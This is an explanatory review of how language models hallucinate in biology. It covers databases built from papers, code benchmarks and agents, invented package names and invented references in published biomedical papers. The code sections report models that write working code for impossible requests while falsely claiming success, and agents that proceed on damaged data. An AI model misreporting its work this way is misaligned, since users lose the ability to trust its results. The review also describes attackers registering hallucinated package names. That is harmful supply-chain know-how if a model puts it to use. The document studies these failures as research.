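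The filter also does not show how many substrates GPT-4 invented for enzymes that it correctly labelled as plant enzymes. Finding those requires reading the papers, and Smith and colleagues checked only one family in full, the BAHDs, which supplied 1,429 of the 32,605 entries (4%). Peroxidases, P450s and dioxygenases supplied 68%. The check found no invented substrates among BAHDs, but this is only weak evidence about the families in which GPT-4 was already known to hallucinate. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that full curation might uncover more cases.

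Smith and colleagues used sequence identifiers for a stricter test. They compared the species GPT-4 extracted with the species recorded for the identifier, which would expose a tomato enzyme listed with a rice identifier. However, they could not match about 42% of the entries to any UniProt record. They looked at ten papers whose entries lacked an identifier. GPT-4 had overlooked the identifier in three. Of the other seven, which contained no identifier, four gave the enzymes' sequences only in supplementary files or other sources, and three described enzymes that nobody had linked to a gene. GPT-4 left the field empty for these seven, whereas chatbots asked for identifiers from memory usually gave a wrong one. Because the ten papers were chosen for their missing identifiers, this sample doesn't measure how often GPT-4 invented one elsewhere.

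### Entries that the curators had missed

Of the 795 entries, 237 were correct but absent from the hand-made collection. Smith and colleagues added them to the reference set and graded the output again:

| What they compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Substrates | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Whole reactions | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Some of GPT-4's apparent failures were therefore gaps in the human work. But the 237 entries also included activities that GPT-4 had inferred from an enzyme's name or taken from earlier work mentioned in the paper's references. A strict curator might have left out both kinds on purpose, since the paper itself did not demonstrate them. Smith and colleagues don't say how many entries were of each kind, so the number of real oversights is somewhere below 237.

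### EnzyExtract and the thousandfold error

FuncFetch collects names, whereas EnzyExtract (Wei, Ran and colleagues, 2025, *Finding the dark matter*) collects two measurements of how fast enzymes work. One is k_cat, the number of substrate molecules that one enzyme molecule can convert per second when it has all the substrate it can use. The other is K_m, the concentration of substrate at which the enzyme runs at half its top speed. Wei and colleagues further trained a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini on 52 hand-curated articles, then used it to extract 218,095 rows of data from 137,892 papers.

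Numbers are easier to check than names because a program can search for them in the original document. Wei and colleagues treated a response as hallucinated if the program could not find a large share of its numbers, which flagged 15,444 rows (7.1%). They also flagged rows with repetitive output (4.4%) and rows with numbers in scientific notation (9.6%), where the model might have lost a minus sign in the exponent. They removed all of these rows, although many contained legitimate values.

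The 7.1% is therefore not a hallucination rate, because it includes correct numbers from responses that failed as a whole and leaves out invented numbers in responses that were otherwise sound. The search can also easily match an invented number by accident, since it checks only whether the digits appear, not whether they belong to that enzyme. For example, if the model invents a K_m of 25 and the experiment took place at 25 °C, the program will find the number.

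Wei and colleagues made that comparison by hand for 223 papers. EnzyExtract's precision was 0.84 for k_cat and 0.79 for K_m. Of the 127 wrong K_m values, 49 were off by a factor of 1,000, probably because the software confused "μ" (millionths) with "m" (thousandths). Checking that the number appears in the paper would not catch this error, because a K_m of 5 μM becomes 5 mM.

Some errors arose when tables were converted into text, before the language model read them. When a table loses its alignment, a number can end up under the wrong heading, and a model that copies it accurately will still report the wrong enzyme or substrate. In a separate test on 384 documents, a better conversion tool raised precision for k_cat from 0.71 to 0.80 and recall from 0.68 to 0.86.

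The precision figures have a larger gap, because Wei and colleagues compared the numbers only after the enzyme, organism and substrate had matched the reference. For k_cat, they scored 377 cases and set aside 779 as "unresolved". The matching rules were strict, so many of the unresolved cases may be the same molecule under different names. But an entry that gives an enzyme a substrate it was never tested with would also be unresolved. EnzyExtract's 0.84 therefore mostly measures how well it reads numbers, while FuncFetch's 0.81 for reactions includes the harder task of pairing enzymes with substrates.

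Human curation did no better on the same test. BRENDA, a large curated database of enzymes, had a precision of 0.83 for k_cat and 0.78 for K_m, and 51 of its K_m values were also off by a factor of 1,000. Wei and colleagues checked the original papers for six of the largest disagreements between BRENDA and EnzyExtract, and found that EnzyExtract was right each time. They chose these six because BRENDA appeared to be wrong, so the result confirms that curated databases contain such mistakes but doesn't show how often EnzyExtract would be right when the two disagree.

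### Testing whether the chemistry is possible

Another kind of check examines the molecules rather than the wording of the paper. Lim, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Interpreting biochemical text with language models*. GPT-4 extracts reactions from papers linked to BRENDA, and software converts each molecule's name into text that encodes its structure, such as CCO for ethanol.

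The software then calculates two kinds of measure. One compares structural "fingerprints", which list each molecule's features. An enzyme usually changes only part of its substrate, so the product should resemble the substrate. The other, atom mapping, tries to match each substrate atom to an atom in the products. If GPT-4 has paired a substrate with the product of a different reaction, some atoms will have no match.

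Lim and colleagues used these measures to train a program that classifies reactions as valid or invalid. Databases record valid reactions but rarely impossible ones, so the researchers generated artificial invalid reactions for training. They conclude that the measures predict validity effectively. A possible weakness is that artificial errors may be easier to recognise than GPT-4's, which tend to be plausible.

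This check would find some but not all of the wrong pairings that pass a species filter. If two enzymes in a paper each catalyze a real reaction and GPT-4 swaps the enzymes, both reactions are still chemically possible. The check would miss the swap because its measures describe only the reacting molecules, not the enzyme.

Lim and colleagues also had GPT-4 fill in molecules that a paper leaves out, such as the product when the paper names the enzyme and the starting material. They report that it did so accurately. Smith and colleagues would count an inferred product as a hallucination even if it were correct. Yet inference could supply the donor that many of FuncFetch's incomplete entries lacked. A database could use molecules from both the paper and the model if it recorded the source of each.

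### Six models and 13 papers on mycotoxins

Accuracy can look much higher when the task is narrower. *Large language models accelerate the acquisition of mycotoxin-degrading enzyme information* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models extract facts about enzymes that break down mycotoxins, which are poisons that fungi produce in food and animal feed. The models were given 13 papers and asked for 18 items from each, such as the enzyme's name, its best temperature and its database identifier. Two researchers independently extracted the reference answers, then settled their differences. This table shows the results when each item was a separate question. The number of errors is calculated from the accuracy and the total of 234 questions.

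| Model | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.7% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.0% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11 |
| Claude 2 | 94.9% | 12 |
| Kimi Chat | 89.7% | 24 |
| ChatGLM-3-Turbo | 86.8% | 31 |

Asking for all 18 items at once was 5 to 13 times faster. Claude Sonnet 4 made only one more error this way, but ChatGLM-3-Turbo's accuracy fell to 70.9%. Manual extraction took an average of 26 minutes per paper, while the best models needed less than 10.

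Gao and colleagues also write that even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored below 50% on items that need calculation or inference, such as the enzyme's concentration, but this contradicts its overall accuracy. Each item came up 13 times, so accuracy below 50% on a single item means at least seven errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 made three in the whole test. The weaker models may well have had trouble with those items.

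The choice of papers also helped raise the scores. Gao and colleagues started with 86 papers and picked the 13 with the most complete information. A model is most likely to invent an answer when the paper doesn't contain one, and this selection made such cases rare. The questions were also simpler than FuncFetch's, which required GPT-4 to find every reaction in a paper and match dozens of molecules to the right enzymes. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy of 98.7% and GPT-4's recall of 0.49 are therefore not a direct comparison of the two models.

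### The same kind of fact, recalled from memory

In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only lists of genes, without papers, and asked how the genes' products interact. These models are considerably newer than those in the extraction studies.

Tewari and colleagues used three signalling networks that researchers had assembled by hand from the literature. Such a network describes how a cell passes a signal along, for example from a hormone at its surface to the genes that respond. The team gave the models each gene list in batches of 20 and repeated every run ten times. They then simulated each network and compared its predictions with published experiments.

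| Network | Reactions recovered | Correct predictions, model's network | Correct predictions, curated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement of heart muscle cells | 38–64% | 6–33% | 95% |
| Activation of fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) | 24–60% | 17–22% | 82% |
| Response of cells to stretching | 29–65% | 6–15% | 77% |

The models did well on pathways shared by many kinds of cell and on hormones and their receptors. They did worse on how particular cells control their genes and on how proteins sense stretching, about which less is known. This agrees with the prediction that models make more errors on facts that are rare in their training text.

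The simulations did much worse than the share of recovered reactions might suggest. A signal often has to pass through several reactions, and one missing link stops it. If a model recalls each reaction with a probability of 60%, it will have all the links of a four-step chain only

0.6^4 = 13%

of the time, assuming that the gaps are independent. A curator who accepted a network with 60% of the right reactions would have a diagram that looks mostly complete and a simulation that mostly fails.

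The models also proposed many reactions that the curated networks don't contain. Tewari and colleagues tentatively count these as false positives but warn that some may be real interactions that the curators left out. The main simulations excluded these reactions. Including them improved the predictions for the fibroblast network and made little difference for the other two. The prompt specified "more than 0" interactions, which gave the models no way to abstain and may have encouraged guessing.

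Accuracy would be a misleading measure for this task. The heart-cell network has 106 components, so 106² = 11,236 connections are possible, but the curated version contains only 191 of them. A program that always answered "no connection" would be 98.3% accurate while finding none of the 191.

For the core metabolism of *E. coli*, the models recovered 42 to 60 of the 66 reactions (64% to 91%). A reaction counted only if every substrate, product and quantity matched. Most of the resulting networks still failed as simulations, because they either had no workable solution or predicted that the bacteria would not grow on any food source. A few of the networks from Gemini and Claude came close to the curated model.

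These recovery rates are not clearly lower than FuncFetch's recall of 0.49 for reactions, and for *E. coli* they are higher. Much of this is because textbooks have covered the central metabolism of *E. coli* for generations, while a plant acyltransferase may appear in one or two papers. A fair comparison would test the same model on the same enzymes with and without the papers, which none of these studies did. Whatever the rates, extraction has the practical advantage of giving curators a paper to check each entry against, which recall from memory does not.

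### What human curators still do

Curated databases aim for error rates close to zero, so they can't accept a workflow that gets nearly one reaction in five wrong. According to *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, none of the major curated databases is known to add facts extracted by AI without human review. The Gene Ontology requires a trained curator to verify the experimental evidence behind each fact. Mistakes in its 1.2 million experimental annotations would spread, because computer programs and curators have used them to infer more than a billion others.

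Only about 100 to 200 people in the world work full time as curators, and reviewing a model's output adds to their work. If each of FuncFetch's 32,605 entries took two minutes to check, one person would need about 27 weeks.

Review goes faster when the model shows where it found each fact. GOFlowLLM, a workflow for papers on microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), shows the curator a proposed GO term, the supporting passage and the model's reasoning. It processed 6,996 articles in 57 hours and proposed 1,826 annotations. In a sample, curators agreed with 86.7% of the terms, found the evidence adequate for 93.3% and judged the reasoning sound for 91.7%. They could usually decide without opening the article, which cut the time by an estimated 80%. But they accepted the reasoning more often than the term, so in at least 5% of cases they rejected a term whose reasoning they had judged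 sound, and a hurried reviewer might have missed those errors.

Curators also have to know when a paper is out of date. Biologists once believed that the human protein STK19 was a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. Later work showed that it has no such activity and helps repair DNA instead. A model that extracts the kinase activity from one of the old papers would reproduce the paper's claim accurately, but the resulting entry would be false and could still pass every automatic check described above.

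## Running the code that models write

A biologist can test a program by running it, which is not possible with a gene identifier or an enzyme reaction. If the code uses something that does not exist, it normally stops with an error. But code that runs can still give a wrong result, and such errors matter more as models get better at writing code that runs.

### Four ways for code to fail

The examples in this table are made up.

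| Failure | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | A script loads a package for reading DNA-methylation files that nobody has published | An error at the first line |
| Invented function or parameter | A script calls a nonexistent function of Biopython, a real package, to turn Ensembl identifiers into gene symbols | An error when the script reaches that line |
| Wrong computation | A script reads a file that numbers DNA letters from 0 as if it numbered them from 1 | A complete result in which every gene starts one letter off |
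| Invented data or results | A script can't find the gene-expression file and fills the table with random numbers | A normal-looking plot of data that nobody measured |

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) suggests telling hallucinations from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what it relies on. Numbering DNA letters incorrectly is a bug because a debugger could correct the numbering, but calling a nonexistent function is a hallucination because debugging can't make that function work.

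Some code that seems invented is actually outdated. Miranda-Pena and colleagues describe a model that used an "imaginary" option of a chart function in Matplotlib, a Python plotting package. Earlier versions of Matplotlib had that option, so the model was probably repeating old code.

### BioCoder and the value of a second try

*BioCoder* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of biological code written by models. It asked models to write 1,026 Python functions and 1,243 Java methods, drawn from 28 collections of bioinformatics software, based on a description of each. It also included 253 exercises from Rosalind, a website that teaches bioinformatics through programming problems. A program marked the functions and methods by running the model's code and the original code on the same randomly generated inputs and comparing the outputs. The Rosalind exercises had fixed test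 cases instead.

A model writes different code each time, so Tang and colleagues let each model try every problem 20 times. They reported Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts passes all the tests. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, then

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that K programs drawn from the n all fail. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

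The same set of programs can look like a failure or a complete success, depending on the K in Pass@K. If 2 of 20 programs pass, Pass@1 is 10% (1 − 18/20), Pass@5 is 45% (1 − 8,568/15,504), and Pass@20 is 100%.

This table shows three models' scores with the prompt that suited each best.

| Model | Python, Pass@1 | Python, Pass@20 | Rosalind, Pass@1 | Rosalind, Pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.4% | 52.2% | 24.3% | 50.2% |
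| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.8% | 47.8% | 23.7% | 40.7% |
| StarCoder | 4.7% | 27.2% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

Tang and colleagues summarise the results as about 50% for the GPT models and up to 25% for the smaller ones. These figures roughly match the Pass@20 scores. Pass@1 is closer to ordinary use, because a biologist without a test case can't tell which of 20 programs is correct.

The scores also seem to be based on far fewer than 2,269 problems. GPT-4's 52.2% equals 82 out of 157, and 157 is the number of Python functions in the public part of BioCoder.

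BioCoder also measures silent errors. With its best prompt, GPT-4 wrote 4,140 programs for the Python and Java problems. Of these, 1,660 passed, 1,384 crashed or contained invalid syntax, and 1,094 ran to the end but gave different outputs from the original code. Among the programs that finished, 40% were wrong, and a user who checked only for error messages would have accepted them.

The results reveal little about how often models invent packages, because the prompts listed the packages that each function needed. The surrounding code also helped the models write correct functions. When GPT-4 received only a summary of the task, without the definitions of the classes and functions that its code had to use, its Pass@1 score in Python fell from 38% to 13%.

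### Alignment scripts and volcano plots

GeneTuring's two programming modules gave models more freedom. A script that finds the chromosome or species of a stretch of DNA has to query a copy of the genome or an online search service with the sequence, then extract the answer from the result. Shang and colleagues then ran the models' code.

GPT-3.5, Gemini Advanced and GPT-4o without web access often wrote code that failed or gave a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on one of the two tasks and failed the other. GPT-4o with web access wrote working code for both, as did SeqSnap, a version of GPT-4o that Shang and colleagues connected to NCBI's databases. Common errors included misusing genomic libraries, mishandling biological data and calling functions that do not exist, but Shang and colleagues do not count these separately.

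The web version of GPT-4o also had an easier request, because it could answer freely while the other models had to return only Python code.

Forero got a very different result when six free chatbots each wrote one script in R, a programming language for statistics, to draw a volcano plot of gene activity. All six scripts ran and drew the expected figure, although some plots had more labels than others.

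The tasks probably explain most of this contrast. A volcano plot needs a table of numbers and a few standard plotting functions that appear in many tutorials, whereas an alignment script depends on outside resources, each with its own address, format and rules. Six scripts is also a small sample. If each chatbot had only a 70% chance of success, all six would still succeed 12% of the time.

The same chatbots often misread finished volcano plots, so a biologist who wants to know which genes became more active would do better to ask the chatbot for code that lists them than to show it the plot.

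### Agents that run a whole analysis

By 2026, many biologists could have an agent run code for them instead of copying it out of a chat window. An agent combines a language model with a program that lets the model run commands, read the output and try again. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten complete analyses, including finding the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in a family and identifying the viruses in the faeces of a sick dolphin.

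Claude Opus 4.5 completed every step of every task. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90% of the steps, and the best model with freely available weights, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%. These results come from single runs with the best of three agent programs. The choice of program made a large difference for some models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which completed 97% of the steps with one program and 68% with another.

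GPT-5.1 graded the agents' work, with instructions to prioritize completion over correct results, ignore placeholder steps, and guard against invented values by checking that the files from earlier steps existed. This grading could catch an agent that made up its final table, but not one that ran every step on the wrong data.

Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on nine of the tasks to see how stable the results were. They compared the final answers with the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap that GeneTuring uses for gene aliases. These are the results for six of the tasks.

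| Task | Average overlap between runs |
|---|---|
| Find the cystic fibrosis mutation | 1.00 |
| Count RNA molecules in simulated data | 1.00 |
| Find genes that differ between two states of a yeast | 0.98 |
| Identify viruses in the dolphin sample | 0.67 |
| Find genes that respond to exercise in muscle cells | 0.11 |
| Find mutations in evolved *E. coli* | 0.00 |

The average over the nine tasks is 0.48. Fa and colleagues give 0.43, apparently because they divided by ten. Some of the disagreement may come from labels, since two runs that number the positions in a genome differently would appear to share no mutations even if they found the same ones. But the runs also differed in their methods. In the RNA task, two runs used the same options for the counting program, and the other two each added their own. The answers still agreed on that clean, simulated data. On messier data, such differences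 could change the conclusions without causing an error message.

Fa and colleagues then damaged some of the input files. The agent noticed the damage in seven of the ten tasks, but in at least four of those it carried on, for example by looking for other data to use. In the cystic fibrosis task, the sample information was scrambled and contradicted the request, but the agent did not notice and reported an incorrect result.

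In another test, Fa and colleagues added a decoy file that the agent should have ignored. The agent used the wrong data in two of the ten tasks. In one, it loaded every file with a certain ending and so included a genome from an unrelated organism. In the other, it searched a database of viruses when the task was about bacteria. The files and databases were all real, so checking that they existed would not have caught either mistake.

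Adding 800 to 1,900 words of irrelevant background to the request reduced the share of steps completed by an average of 28 percentage points. Fa and colleagues ran each of these three tests only once per task, and the results varied widely. In the *E. coli* task, completion rose by 75 points with the extra text, which is hard to explain except as chance.

The models in this study date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Newer models may handle damaged files better, but a high completion rate alone would not show this. Researchers have also published more specialised tests, such as scBench for single-cell data and EpiBench for epigenomics. *OmicsBench* (2026) uses analyses the size of a whole research study.

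### How often models invent packages

Programmers install most packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on a broad range of programming questions. They collected package names from installation commands in the answers, and asked each model which packages its code needed and which might help with the question. They counted a name as hallucinated if the registry did not list it.

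Commercial models invented about 5% of the packages they named, and open models about 21%. Together, they named 205,474 different packages that did not exist. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated the same prompt, about 45% of the invented names came back every time.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026.

| Model | Invented share of all packages named | Python only | Responses with an invented package |
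|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package but the lowest per response. Its per-response rate is low partly because it declined or returned no usable code for 32% of the prompts, and those responses can't contain invented packages.

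These figures come from the November 2026 version of the study. Earlier versions, the first from May, gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. Churilov lowered the rates after checking the names against the live registries and finding that the old method had counted some correct code as hallucinated. In Python, the name that a script loads can differ from the name of the package. Biopython, for example, is loaded as "Bio". A checker that does not account for these differences can flag correct code as a hallucination.

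The best commercial models have therefore barely improved on this measure since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 3.6%. The open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, did far better than the open models of 2024. The comparison is approximate, because Churilov took names from installation commands and from the code itself and did not ask the follow-up questions that Spracklen and colleagues used. The models also worked without tools, whereas an agent that tries to install a nonexistent package will at least get an error.

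Rates are much higher when the user's request already contains a false name. In a test published in September 2026, Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open models 270 requests that no program can satisfy, many of which ask for a package or feature that does not exist. The models accepted 94% of the requests for nonexistent npm packages and 63% of those for nonexistent PyPI packages. The five largest models still accepted half of the PyPI requests.

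DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both studies. It invented 4.8% of the packages it named in Churilov's test, but accepted all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages in the test by Dasu and colleagues. These rates can both be right because Churilov let the model choose the package, whereas Dasu and colleagues supplied a false name that the model had to contradict. A biologist who only half remembers a package's name may also give the model a false one.

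The models were much better at spotting misspellings of real names, catching 86% of them. The wording of the request also affected the hallucination rate, which was 64% when the request asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

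None of these three studies measured how often models invent package names for CRAN or Bioconductor, the main registries for R packages, or for Bioconda, which distributes biological software. Biologists get many of their tools from these sources. Specialised packages appear less often in training text than popular ones, so the rates for these sources could be higher, but the figures for PyPI and npm can't show by how much.

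### Are invented functions harmless?

In a March 2025 blog post, *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer Simon Willison argued that people worry too much about functions that models invent, because running the code produces an error. The user can then fix the line or paste the error message back into the chat, and some agents do this automatically. A false statement in an essay produces no error message. Willison thinks the real danger is mistakes that the computer does not catch, so programmers have to test what the code does.

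The BioCoder results suggest that silent errors are more serious than crashes. GPT-4 wrote 1,094 programs that ran but gave wrong output, and these were harder to notice than the ones that crashed. A biologist loses a few minutes to an invented function, but a miscounted DNA position can end up in a published result.

However, Dasu and colleagues estimate that 43% of the code hallucinations in their test would compile and run. Many of these came from requests for something mathematically impossible, where a model wrote working code and falsely claimed that it met the request. Among hallucinations involving nonexistent packages and features, 77% would fail when the computer tried to install, load or call them, and 18% would run. In the ones that would run, the model had written ordinary code and given it the fictional name. Similarly, if a biologist asked for a made-up method of correcting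 gene-expression data, a model might write code for a simple average and label it with the method's name.

For packages, Willison's argument also depends on the invented name staying unused. Once an attacker has published malicious code under that name, the package installs without an error message. On a laboratory's computer, the code could reach unpublished data or patients' records.

Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented package names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malicious code. Most of the others looked ordinary, but Churilov did not inspect their contents, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had previously removed.

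The risk from any single suggestion is therefore small, but it is the clearest exception to Willison's rule. The risk is probably lower for Bioconductor, which reviews new packages before accepting them, than for PyPI and npm, which do not.

### Repairing code after an error

The simplest remedy is to give the model the error message and ask for a correction. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested a version of this on three collections of Python problems, none specific to biology. They gave each failed program and its error to OpenAI's o3-mini and asked for a fix. These are the results for programs that GPT-4 wrote.

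| Collection | Programs that ran, before and after | Correct programs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 (data science) | 76.8% → 85.3% | 47.7% → 49.3% |
| Odex | 57.0% → 67.5% | 35.2% → 43.2% |
| BigCodeBench | 79.6% → 82.6% | 46.0% → 47.2% |

On the data-science problems, repair made another 8.5% of the programs run, but only 1.6% of all the programs became correct. About four out of five of the newly running programs therefore still gave a wrong answer, now without an error message. On Odex, by contrast, about three quarters of the newly running programs were correct.

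A crash at least shows the biologist that something is wrong, but an agent that keeps rewriting its code until the error messages stop may deliver a program that runs but gives wrong results. A small test with a known answer gives better protection. For example, the biologist could run the program on simulated data in which only certain genes differ, and check that it finds those genes.

### Checking code without running it

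Static analysis tools check code for mistakes without running it. They can compare each function call with a description of the package and flag functions that do not exist. This takes little computation and can catch an invented package before anyone tries to install it.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two such tools, Mypy and Pyright, and a set of rules they generated from the packages' documentation. Between 8% and 40% of the models' responses used library features that do not exist. The methods caught between 14% and 85% of these hallucinations, depending on the model and the problems.

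The higher figures make the tools look better than they are, because a tool can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. In a sample of hallucinations from the data-science problems, Mypy and Pyright together flagged 57%, but only 38% for the right reason. After reading 600 cases from the three collections, Miranda-Pena and colleagues estimated that even ideal tools of this kind could detect only 48.5% to 77% of hallucinations.

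One obstacle is that the type of a value in Python can depend on the data. In pandas, a popular package for handling tables, selecting one column gives a different type of object, with different functions, from selecting two. If a program chooses columns only after reading the file, a tool that never opens the file can't always determine whether the next step is valid.

Giving o3-mini a tool's report did not help it much with repairs either. With Pyright's report, 82.1% of GPT-4's data-science programs ran and 48.7% were correct, slightly fewer than without the report.

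### Preventing invented names

A registry has a complete list of its packages, so software can stop a model from writing any other name. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, built a system that does this while the model generates its answer. It works in three steps:

1. The system watches the text for a command that installs a package.
2. When the model is about to write the package's name, the system compares every possible next token with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. It sets the probability of a token to zero if no listed name could begin that way.
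3. It lets the model end the name only when the text matches a complete entry on the list.

Outside installation commands, the model writes as usual.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on five small open models from 2023 and 2024. Without it, 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages that the models recommended did not exist. The system reduced that rate to zero for all five, as its design guarantees. Responses took 7% to 28% longer, an average delay of less than 0.6 seconds for every model, and scores on a standard programming test did not change.

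Other methods reduced the rate without eliminating it. For DeepSeek-Coder, the rate was 8.4% without any of these methods, 5.8% when the prompt included relevant package names from a search, and 7.6% when the model checked its own answer. In a separate experiment, further training on examples without invented packages cut the same model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on the programming test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

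PackMonitor needs access to the probability of every token, which chatbot companies rarely give users. It also does not change the code itself, so a script can still try to load a package that does not exist.

More importantly, the system checks that a package exists but not that it does what the user asked for. A model that would have invented a name must now write a real one, which may belong to an unrelated package. A biologist who asked for a tool to read methylation data could get the name of the wrong package, and the installation would succeed.

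The list also does not protect against an attacker who has already registered an invented name, because the malicious package is then on the list. For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues warn that checking names against a registry gives a false sense of security. A laboratory could instead use a shorter list of packages that its own staff have examined. PackMonitor would work with such a list too, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

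## Invented references in published biomedical papers

Tests of language models count the false references a model writes, but not how many get past authors, reviewers and editors. In *Fabricated citations*, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported 4,046 references to nonexistent papers in 2,810 published biomedical papers.

Topaz had nearly published an invented reference too, according to an interview with Lin Zichen (林姿辰, 2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. A chatbot that Topaz used to polish a commentary had added it. Topaz checked the references and missed it, but a journal editor caught it.

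### How the audit worked

Topaz and colleagues used the open-access part of PubMed Central. It held 2,471,758 papers published between January 1, 2023 and February 18, 2026, with 125.6 million references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* and HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) describe most of the steps:

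1. A program extracted the references and kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier (PMID), the number under which PubMed files a paper. It dropped the other 23%.
2. It looked up each PMID and compared the title and other details on record with those in the citing paper.
3. A series of filters, including a language model, removed harmless mismatches such as shortened titles.
4. The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If it found the cited paper, it recorded a wrong identifier. If no database listed the paper, it classed the reference as invented.
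5. Human reviewers checked the program's decisions on a sample.

The second step checks for a match, and the fourth checks for existence. Checking only that each PMID exists would have missed the invented references, because their PMIDs belong to real but unrelated papers.

Language models can pair invented titles with the identifiers of real papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early test in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. All five titles were invented, and the PMIDs led to unrelated papers. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health, and 35 of its 176 references were invented. GPT-4o gave a DOI, another publication identifier, for 33 of the invented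 references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) points out, however, that few journals ask authors for PMIDs. Software at the publisher or at PubMed Central probably adds most of the PMIDs in published papers by looking for a similar paper. If so, the audit could catch an invented reference only when the software had wrongly matched it to a real paper, and the true number of invented references could be far higher than 4,046.

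### False alarms among 97 million references

The audit classed about one reference in 24,000 as invented. When something is this rare, even a very accurate program can raise more false alarms than true ones. If it wrongly flagged just 0.01% of 97 million genuine references, it would produce 9,700 false alarms. Suppose there were also 4,000 invented references and the program caught every one. Its precision would be

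4,000 / (4,000 + 9,700) = 29%,

so about seven in ten of the flagged references would be genuine.

Topaz told Lin that false alarms were the project's hardest technical problem. Topaz and colleagues estimated the precision at 91% based on the human check, so about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are probably not invented, or one false alarm for every 270,000 references checked.

The check covered 500 records. If the program had classed all 500 as invented references, the sampling error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. More uncertainty comes from how the reviewers chose and judged the records. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that considerable detail about the methods was missing.

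Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit also has no estimate of recall, the share of invented references it caught. Filters strict enough to remove nearly all false alarms may also have removed many invented references.

### A twelvefold or a fourteenfold rise

| Period | Invented references per 10,000 papers | Papers with at least one |
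|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 4 | 1 in 2,828 |
| All of 2025 | Not reported | 1 in 458 |
| October to December 2025 | 51.3 | Not reported |
| January 1 to February 18, 2026 | 56.9 | 1 in 277 |

News reports describe the rise as "12-fold" or "more than 12-fold", although an increase from 4 to 56.9 is about 14-fold. CIDRAP gives the period as 2023 through 2025, and the rate for the last quarter of 2025 was just under 13 times the rate for 2023. The share of papers affected rose only about tenfold by early 2026, because the average affected paper now contains more invented references.

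False alarms are unlikely to explain the increase. If they occurred at a steady rate, they would account for about 1.5 references per 10,000 papers in every period, which is more than a third of the 2023 figure but very little of the 2026 figure. Subtracting them would steepen the rise to roughly 20-fold.

Of the affected papers, 91% had one or two invented references, and the other 246 had three or more. The worst case that Topaz and colleagues describe is a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were invented. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors.

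Review articles had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000, compared with 10.6 for other papers. These are probably rates of affected papers rather than invented references, because the whole collection had 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 invented references per 10,000. Topaz suggested to Lin that authors often use AI to summarise literature for a review. But reviews also have longer reference lists, so they would be affected more often even if each reference were equally likely to be invented.

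According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers (all but about 45) by the time of the audit. Many of the unaddressed papers were only months old, so the high percentage partly reflects how recent the problem is.

Editors disagree about what publishers should do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting any paper with an invented reference. Topaz would retract a paper if its conclusions depend on the invented references, and correct it if one or two of them are incidental.

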